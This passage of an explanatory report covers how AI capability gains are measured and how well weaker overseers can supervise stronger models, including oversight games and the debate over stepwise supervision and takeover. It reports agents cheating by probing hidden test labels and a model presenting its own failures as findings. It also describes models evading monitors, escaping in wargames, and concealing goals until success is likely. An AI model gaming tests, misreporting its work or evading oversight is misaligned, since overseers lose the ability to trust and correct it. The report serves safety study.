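Users also value things other than capability. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) had called Fable 5 the most powerful coding model they had ever tested, but also slow and hard to understand. They found Fable 5.1 more powerful, and much faster and friendlier. The two models are only about 1.5 points apart on the ECI, but the index doesn't measure speed or clarity, which accounted for a large part of the improvement they described.

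Fable 5.2, the record holder since November, is probably 5 or 6 points above Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks most users won't find it noticeably better than Opus 5.5 and should save it for difficult, complex or long tasks. If both models handle a request well, the user can't tell which is stronger.

The same problem affects ratings based on head-to-head comparisons, such as Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is:

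share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports ratings from AA-3D, a leaderboard with 55 tasks in which models build interactive 3D scenes. Fable 5.2 had 1,271 points and Opus 5.5 had 1,202, which means Fable 5.2 would win about 60% of comparisons between them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,204, two points above Opus 5.5, although Anthropic ranks it below Opus 5.5. Ratings for one kind of task can't measure the size of a general step, and ratings for easy requests would probably understate it.

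### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

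The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The table combines later results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with results Anthropic published with the release of Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

| Model | Projects done to a professional standard | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 1 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 1 to 23 |
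| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 1 to 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 1 to 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 1 to 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | 1 to 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 1 to 1.4 |

Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by 20 percentage points and Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 7.5, but the two leads are closer in odds. Fable 5.2 had about 2.6 times the odds of Opus 5.5, and Fable 5 had about 2.1 times the odds of Opus 4.8. Each lead corresponds to roughly 5 points on the ECI, so the steps are fairly similar in size on both the index and the freelance work. A client would still notice the step to Fable 5.2 far more, because it raised the number of acceptable projects from about 50 to about 100.

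Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the three models it tested in mid-2026 a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticises each draft until it accepts the draft or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. These changes make the comparison with Opus 4.6 less reliable than the one between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

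The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with a frontier model that opened both versions and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. It adjusted this judge to match human verdicts on four older models, which averaged 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge ranked the models almost correctly but greatly exaggerated the step from the older models to the newer ones.

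In one project, for example, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D and deliver realistic images of it. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect it, and current AI models are weak at that kind of work.

OpenAI's GDPval has a milder version of the problem. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, OpenAI designed the tasks with professionals from 44 occupations who had an average of 14 years' experience. The automated grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

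### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work, because an employee still had to find and fix the mistakes. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

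Hong repeated the test in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI. Neither met the standard, nor did the other four models tested. Fable 5.2 scored more than 5 points above Fable 5.1 on the index, but an employer still could not have relied on it to do whole tasks.

This pass mark can hide a lot of progress, and can make it look sudden when a model finally reaches the mark. Fable 5.1 had already reached it on one task, making a basic chart, which it could usually do acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step and has removed the task from the test. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the test however much they improve.

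METR found a similar gap in programming. Its list of research notes, *Notas de investigación*, summarises a study of code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. All the changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

### How much faster do people work with a stronger model?

The obvious way to measure a model's usefulness is to have people do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down by about 20%. It started a larger study that August, but many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) says this probably made the estimated benefit too low, and that it was hard to measure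 the time developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

Comparing two AI models doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

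Fable 5 came out four months after Opus 4.6 and scored 7 or 8 points higher on the ECI. By the rough rule that 5 points double the time horizon, it should have been able to complete tasks nearly three times as long. People's speed increased by less, which would make sense if they still spent part of their time deciding what to try and checking results. But this was a pilot with a single task, and the running time of a script is very easy to measure. A task with a less obvious goal could give a quite different ratio.

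Most other evidence on productivity comes from people's own estimates. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic's staff had estimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about four times. METR (2026) notes that both surveys came with strong warnings against taking the figures literally.

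The two surveys also measured different things. AI changes which tasks people choose to do, so someone may be four times as fast at a task without producing four times as much value. For example, a researcher who can make charts quickly may make many that aren't needed.

Anthropic also asked 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview's strengths and limits as a researcher. In the system card, Anthropic calls the model a "larger jump in capabilities than most previous model releases", but also gives examples of it falling short of the company's own research scientists and engineers. These findings are compatible, since a model can improve a great deal and still be unable to replace a researcher. With only 18 people, one changed answer moves a result by almost 6 percentage points, so the survey provides little evidence about the size of the step.

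### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task AI can handle in real research. Most benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark, so they favour clear-cut problems over the messier ones researchers deal with. Naam compares the benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published in November 2026 on how agents perform inside the two companies.

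Naam converts ECI scores into predicted time horizons. At 80% success, the horizons predicted for the companies' models are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as the one Google observed. For the best public model in September, the same method gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's observed horizon and 177 times Google's, so the observed horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

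When OpenAI said its research "intern" can do some tasks of a few days, it was describing the longest tasks the system can do and gave no success rate, so the claim may be compatible with the twelve-minute figure despite the large gap. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a more useful figure. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours.

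METR's 50% horizon for the best public models in November was 27 hours, about ten times as long as OpenAI's. The gap is probably similar at 80% success. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon, and at that ratio METR's 80% horizon would be roughly two hours, compared with OpenAI's 12 minutes. A tenfold gap is large, but much smaller than a 133-fold gap.

Naam responds to three objections. One is that some of the tasks in real research are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work, whereas a benchmark's tasks are supposed to be solvable. Impossible tasks lower the success rate at every length:

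observed success = (1 − share of impossible tasks) × success on the others

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours on possible tasks, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. If every task were possible, it would complete 80% of one-hour tasks. If 15% of tasks are impossible, it has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only on tasks of about 15 minutes or less. Its 50% horizon falls much less, to about 2.8 hours. These results are close to OpenAI's two figures, though other assumptions would fit them too.

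Impossible tasks could therefore explain why the 80% horizon is so short. They don't fully explain the tenfold gap at 50%, and they could explain slow growth only if they make up a rising share of tasks. That share might be rising, since OpenAI says its agents are taking on increasingly complex work. If researchers assign harder tasks whenever they get a better model, the success rate can stay flat while the model improves.

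The choice of index is a weaker objection, because no plausible error in the index is as large as a factor of 33. That factor is five doublings, or about 25 ECI points, which is more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Converting ECI points into hours is unreliable for the strongest models, because METR's old tasks couldn't measure horizons beyond 16 hours, but METR's direct measurement avoids the conversion and still leaves a tenfold gap.

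Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't rule this out, because Anthropic has published much less about how its agents perform in its own research and redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment. But Fable 5.2 was only about 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the ECI, which is equivalent to about one doubling and too little to account for the gap.

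Naam is probably right that horizons for real research are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, and METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks. Naam's claim that horizons are growing slowly has less support. At METR's pace, they would only a little more than double from June to October, and a change in the tasks researchers delegate could easily hide that growth.

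### How well did forecasters do?

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

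Such errors can build up even when no single model is a surprise. A forecaster who expects 7 ECI points a year when the true pace is 14 will be 7 points too low after one year and 14 after two, even if every model is exactly on the true trend. From late 2024 to June 2026, the record-setting models stayed within about 2 points of a straight line, so most of the forecasters' error in that period probably came from misjudging the pace.

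For the reasoning models, the old trend line was wrong about both the initial jump and the pace of progress afterwards. By June 2026, the faster pace had added more to the error than the initial jump had. A developer can correct an error about pace by updating the trend line every few months, but may not discover an error about the next model until that model exists.

Cotra's forecasts show the risk of reading too much into one model. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 60% chance that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be between 15 and 40 hours. After METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the central forecast from 24 hours to more than 100, partly because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and agents had built a C compiler and converted a large game to run on a different system. Cotra also suspected that time horizons would become less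 meaningful at such lengths, because a month of work is easier to divide into separate pieces than an hour. METR's November figure of 27 hours is within the January range but only about a quarter of the revised forecast.

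## How large a gap can an AI overseer handle?

Researchers have tested weak overseers on stronger models in two main ways. Some train the stronger model on the weaker one's judgments and measure how much it learns. Others have the weaker model check the stronger one's work and count the mistakes it catches. Both methods use tasks with known answers so that researchers can tell how well the supervision worked.

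### Training a strong model on weak labels

The best-known experiment of the first kind comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper by OpenAI's Superalignment team. The team had a small model supervise a much larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising models much smarter than themselves.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. The researchers also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers to find the best score it could have reached. The large model usually did better than the small one that taught it, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They explain this by saying that the large model already understands the task from pretraining, so even poor labels can be enough to show it what people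 want.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct answers. If the large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, so the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% means the large model does no better than the small one, and 100% means the small model's labels worked as well as correct answers.

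Because PGR is a share of the gap, the same PGR can correspond to very different shortfalls. In the example, the large model ends up 15 points below its ceiling. If the teacher had scored 80%, a PGR of 50% would have left the model only 5 points below.

### How recovery changed with the gap

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The effect of the gap depended on the task.

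On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, recovery was above 20% even with the weakest teachers and often above 50% for the largest students. Recovery rose when either the teacher or the student was stronger, so a wider gap lowered recovery only when it came from using a weaker teacher.

On chess puzzles, students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap when the gap was wider, whether the teacher was weaker or the student was stronger. They recovered more than 40% for some small gaps and close to zero with the weakest teachers.

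In the third task, reward modelling, a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Recovery was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. This is the most worrying of the three results for stepwise supervision, because judging answers is a large part of an overseer's job.

On the language tasks, rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, raised median recovery at the largest gap from about 25% to nearly 80%, but did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. With large gaps, students tended to improve at first and then get worse as they learned the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the best point would have helped, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

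Burns and colleagues thought their setup might make the problem look easier than it will be. Their students were not especially good at imitating small models, whereas a future model may be very good at predicting what its human supervisors would say, and may give that as its answer. The students' pretraining data also probably included examples of people solving similar tasks, which won't be true for superhuman tasks.

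### What later experiments have added

The largest improvement in recovery came from AI agents doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The student had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The Claude agents reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

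The same method reached 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, according to Anthropic. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The experiment used a single pair of models, so it provides no evidence on how recovery changes with the size of the gap between models.

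Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) did vary the gap in *Trust Functions*, keeping the smallest OLMo2 model as the teacher throughout. They added a filter, a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to estimate whether each label is correct, and trained the student only on the labels it rated most likely to be correct. The table gives average percentage scores on five multiple-choice tests.

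| Student | Before training | Trained on weak labels | Trained on filtered weak labels | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Without the filter, training on weak labels gave the smallest student 91% of the improvement that correct answers would have given it, but gave the largest only 12%. With the filter, the largest got 96%. Larger students didn't always do worse without the filter. With a small Qwen3 model as the teacher, students of every size got between 71% and 87% of the possible improvement, and the largest did as well as any.

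These percentages measure improvement over the untrained student, so they are not PGRs, and the two measures can differ greatly. Under the formula Burns and colleagues used, the 13B student's result without the filter is a PGR of about 83%, because the student was far better than its teacher before any training. A high PGR can therefore mean that the student needed little teaching.

The filter also needs some correct answers to learn from. These answers can come from a different test in the same format, but the filter worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A developer would have to trust the filter on work for which nobody has correct answers.

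### Do chains of small steps help?

Burns and colleagues tried a version of stepwise supervision by adding two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student, with each model trained on labels from the one before. On chess, the chain did clearly better than one big step, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. They found this difference unsurprising, because chess was the only task on which recovery fell as the student got larger.

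Two studies from 2026 had opposite results on whether chains beat direct training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that with their filter, a chain beat direct training by a growing margin as students got larger. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a different training method, in which the student learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. Its chains ran from a 0.5-billion-parameter model to one with up to 14 billion. Every chain did slightly worse than direct training by the smallest teacher (76.8% against 77.7% for the 14-billion-parameter student), and longer chains ended with slightly lower scores than shorter ones.

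The filter may explain the disagreement, though nobody has tested this directly. An intermediate model helps only if it gives the next model something the original teacher couldn't, and filtering at every step should stop some errors from passing up the chain.

There is also some evidence that a smaller gap helps within a single step. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger alignment gains when the teacher and student were closer in size. But its best result came from two models of the same size, and stronger students also gained more, so it is hard to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the student's strength.

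### Catching a stronger model's mistakes

An overseer that checks finished work faces a different problem, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but they are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's answers on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each pair, they measured the share of wrong answers that the checker rejected.

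One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all checkers showed a similar pattern in all three subjects. Wrong answers from weak models contained contradictions or obvious slips, while those from strong models tended to contain one early mistake, such as an overlooked case, followed by reasoning consistent with it.

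A lower catch rate doesn't always mean that more errors get through. Suppose the weaker model is wrong on 50 of 100 problems and the stronger one on 10. At the catch rates above, 16 wrong answers from the weaker model would get past the checker, but only about 8 from the stronger one. This is reassuring only if the errors are unintentional. A model that chooses when to be wrong could make any number of errors, and the checker would miss most of them.

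Checkers that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. But on the hardest mathematics problems, their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter checker also shrank as the models they checked got stronger.

Overseers can go out of date as well. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. In every setup on their main mathematics dataset, the judges did worse on the newer answers. Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, and for two of the three models tested, updating an existing judge worked nearly as well as training one from scratch. This suggests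 that a developer should train the overseer on some of the new model's work before relying on it to judge that model. But the retraining used answers already marked right or wrong, and a developer would be short of such marks.

### Elo ratings for overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to relate the chance of successful oversight to the size of the gap. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. Models play both roles against each other, and each receives two Elo ratings based on the results, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. As with other Elo ratings, the difference between the overseer's oversight rating and its opponent's evasion rating gives the overseer's chance of winning. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent would succeed about 24%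 of the time.

The researchers then compare these ratings with each model's general Elo on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when extra intelligence no longer helps. The slopes of the rising sections show whether skill at overseeing or at evading grows faster as models improve.

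| Setting | Overseer's task | Who benefits more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose between two opposing arguments | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Evading model | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

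The gap in the last column is in general Elo, and the rates assume the best number of intermediate steps. Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly an exception, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

All four figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers got past the weakest overseers little more than half the time, so the 10% success rate depends on the fitted lines continuing well beyond the data. Engels and colleagues also told the models to act as adversaries, and they warn that pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. The rates are better evidence that the type of task matters than of what would happen at any particular gap.

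### When several small steps beat one large one

Engels and colleagues also calculated when it is better to divide a gap into steps, with each newly approved model overseeing the next. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Using more steps makes each step easier but adds opportunities to fail.

The best number depends mainly on whether the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable. The table gives the overall chance of success for a gap of 800 Elo points, assuming general ability helps both sides equally.

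| Number of steps | If an overseer beats an equal 97% of the time | If an overseer beats an equal 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 61% | less than 0.01% |

In the first game, dividing the gap into four steps gives the overseer a 91% chance of success at each step, or about a 68% chance of succeeding at all four. Ten steps are worse than four because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. In the second game, a single step works best, though it almost always fails. Smaller steps can't make a method of oversight reliable if it is unreliable even when the overseer and the model are equally capable.

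Among the fitted games, the best number of supervision steps rose as the gap widened in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, it rose to two and then fell back to one, because attackers gained more from extra ability than reviewers did.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues say that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors either build up or fade. It also assumes that a model which passes one step is fully trustworthy at the next. If a hidden fault in the first model made it approve a faulty second one, the third step would be more likely to fail than calculated.

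### Tests on real model pairs

A few newer experiments pair models that companies released one after the other. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model answered a problem and a weaker one judged whether the answer was right. In one version, the stronger model only argued for its answer. In the other, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree.

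The pairs solved either programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The last column gives the critic's effect, in percentage points, on the judge's score, which weights recognising right and wrong answers equally.

| Judge | Stronger model | Task | Judge solves alone | Stronger model solves alone | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 60.5% | 15.7 |
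| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 12.5% | 62.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 65.2% | 73.7% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B | Code | 59.0% | 67.7% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 52.0% | 65.2% | −0.2 (not significant) |

A critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which judges benefited. Where a critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

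The Opus pair is the closest of these to stepwise supervision, because the two models were consecutive flagship releases from one company. The result is encouraging, since a weaker judge got real help across a step of that size. But the help came from the stronger model. An overseer that relies on a copy of the model it is supervising has to trust that copy to criticise honestly, and this experiment gave the models no reason to collude. It also used only 120 puzzles.

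The best form of help may also depend on the gap. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 either debated a question or worked together to settle their disagreement, and judges of different strengths decided the answer. Working together improved results by 6.3% for the weakest judge, but stronger judges did about 3% worse than with debate. The gap was too small to be very informative in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which notes that its proprietary debaters and judges were close in ability. This may partly account for the mixed results with AI judges.

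### Converting these gaps into ECI points

The experiments measure capability gaps by parameters, pretraining compute, Arena ratings or success on a single test. None of these converts reliably into ECI points or time-horizon doublings. Parameters and pretraining compute don't reflect most of the gain from reasoning training. Arena ratings reflect what users like, including style, and many users' requests are too easy to separate strong models. The oversight games used models from before mid-2025, few of which had reasoning training.

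Both models in the Opus pair have known scores, so their gap needs no conversion. They are about 5 ECI points apart, or roughly 1.3 doublings on METR's uncertain estimates.

The Elo gaps in the experiments can be roughly converted to ECI points by comparing how much each measure rises in a year. In the ratings Engels and colleagues used, Google's Gemini Pro scored 1131 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, released about fourteen months later, scored 1356, a rise of about 190 points a year. If a year of progress on the Arena corresponds to a year of progress on the ECI, which is 14 points, then 400 Elo points equal about 29 ECI points. The 3D-scene leaderboard gives a similar estimate of about 29 to 35 ECI points, because Claude Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 there by 69 Elo points and is probably 5 or 6 points ahead on the ECI. The agreement is probably partly luck, since each estimate uses only two models and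 the leaderboard covers one narrow kind of work.

Burns and colleagues' largest gaps could be expressed in doublings using METR's estimate that the time horizon grew from 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, or about 6.5 doublings. Where there is no direct measurement, the table treats 5 ECI points as roughly one doubling.

| Gap in the experiment | ECI points | Time-horizon doublings | Basis |
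|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 | 5 | 1.3 | Direct measurements |
| Widest gap between models in the Elo games (274 points) | about 20 | about 4 | Google's Arena ratings over time |
| 400 Elo points | about 30 | about 6 | Same, extrapolated |
| GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4 | about 32 | about 6.5 | METR's time horizons |

On this mapping, a step of 5 ECI points is about 70 Elo points, and one of 8 points is about 110.

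The last row shows how uncertain such conversions are. Epoch AI's central estimate was that reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and o1 scored about 13 ECI points above GPT-4o. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-2, which is four tenfold increases. If each were worth 13 points, the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 would be 52 points instead of 32. The models in the experiment were also only comparable to GPT-2 and came from a different series.

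Even an accurate conversion would give only an average across skills. Opus 4.6's odds of solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle were nearly four times Opus 4.5's, but an equal ECI step could mean a much smaller difference, or a larger one, on the work an overseer has to check.

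## Does the record fit stepwise supervision?

Long before there was a record to check, people disagreed about whether AI would improve in small enough steps for stepwise supervision. Paul Christiano, who developed iterated amplification, expects progress to be continuous enough that each system can help people handle the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect the abilities that matter most for safety to arrive abruptly, or to make methods that worked on weaker systems fail.

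### The case for gradual growth

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and even that would transform the world. Christiano therefore predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling would be hard to miss, since it means growth of about 19% a year.

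In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano applied the same reasoning to alignment. He expects AI to suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose fixes well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Developers train continuously as ability rises, so he sees no reason a method must survive one huge leap in intelligence. He is most optimistic about reinforcement learning in which the reward function "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained", which is very close to stepwise supervision.

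Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there may be little time between weak and very strong systems, and that an AI takeover could be abrupt. They disagree mainly about what happens before then, and whether weaker systems will give people useful help and failures they can learn from.

### The case for an abrupt change

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people have to align AI correctly on the "first critical try", because nobody can learn from the mistake once a misaligned system is strong enough to kill everyone. Experience with weaker systems helps only if they have the same problems, and he expects many problems to appear later. One is that a model may behave well to deceive its developers. If the timing of this problem is typical, about half of the others will first appear after it. A fast gain in capability could then cause several at once.

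Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour doesn't. Accurate thinking is useful for almost every task, so training on many tasks pushes a model towards the same general methods. Nothing pushes its goals towards the developer's in the same way. Soares imagines a company that trains its AI in games and simulations to follow instructions and accept being shut down, which works until the sharp left turn. Soares compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced a species that invented contraception.

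Neither of them needs the underlying technology to be discontinuous. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky granted that an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses nuclear fission to answer people who find METR's smooth time-horizon curve comforting. If each neutron produces 0.99 new ones on average, a chain reaction that starts with a million neutrons has about 43 left after 1,000 generations, but if each produces 1.01, it has about 21 billion.

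Yudkowsky's example of concealment bears more directly on supervision. A misaligned model that could hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, he argues, while one that could hide everything would act. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model values success at G and loses L if someone catches it. It gains on average by acting only if its chance of success, p, is high enough:

p > L ÷ (G + L)

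If L is nine times G, the threshold is 90%. A model with an 88% chance of success behaves perfectly, and its successor, with a 92% chance, does not. The step between them could be tiny on every benchmark, and the developer would learn almost nothing about the second model from the first one's good record.

Christiano replies that training rewards impressive work, so it selects against models that hide their abilities. This should help developers measure a capability step, but a model that shows all its abilities can still conceal its goals. Christiano also thinks researchers can study deception in advance by producing it deliberately. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but doubts that researchers can foresee all the dangerous problems and reproduce them in the right form.

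### The dispute over automating alignment research

By 2026, much of the argument was about whether AI companies could safely hand alignment research to their models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers had become more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He wrote that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", partly because progress had been so smooth. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

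Leike's optimism also depends on gradual change, which lets Anthropic adjust its safeguards with each model. But he, his colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research have all said more or less that nobody has yet had to do the hardest part, which is overseeing models well beyond human ability.

Critics doubt that developers could recognise good alignment research if an AI produced it. Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* sums up an objection from Yudkowsky and John Wentworth as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI's help because they can't do the research themselves, so an AI trained on their judgments may learn to repeat their bad ideas. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, adds that developers can keep asking for new plans until they get one so complicated that they can't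 find the flaw.

The most detailed criticism is *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. It examines a version of stepwise supervision in which each agent helps people estimate the chance that its successor is secretly pursuing its own aims.

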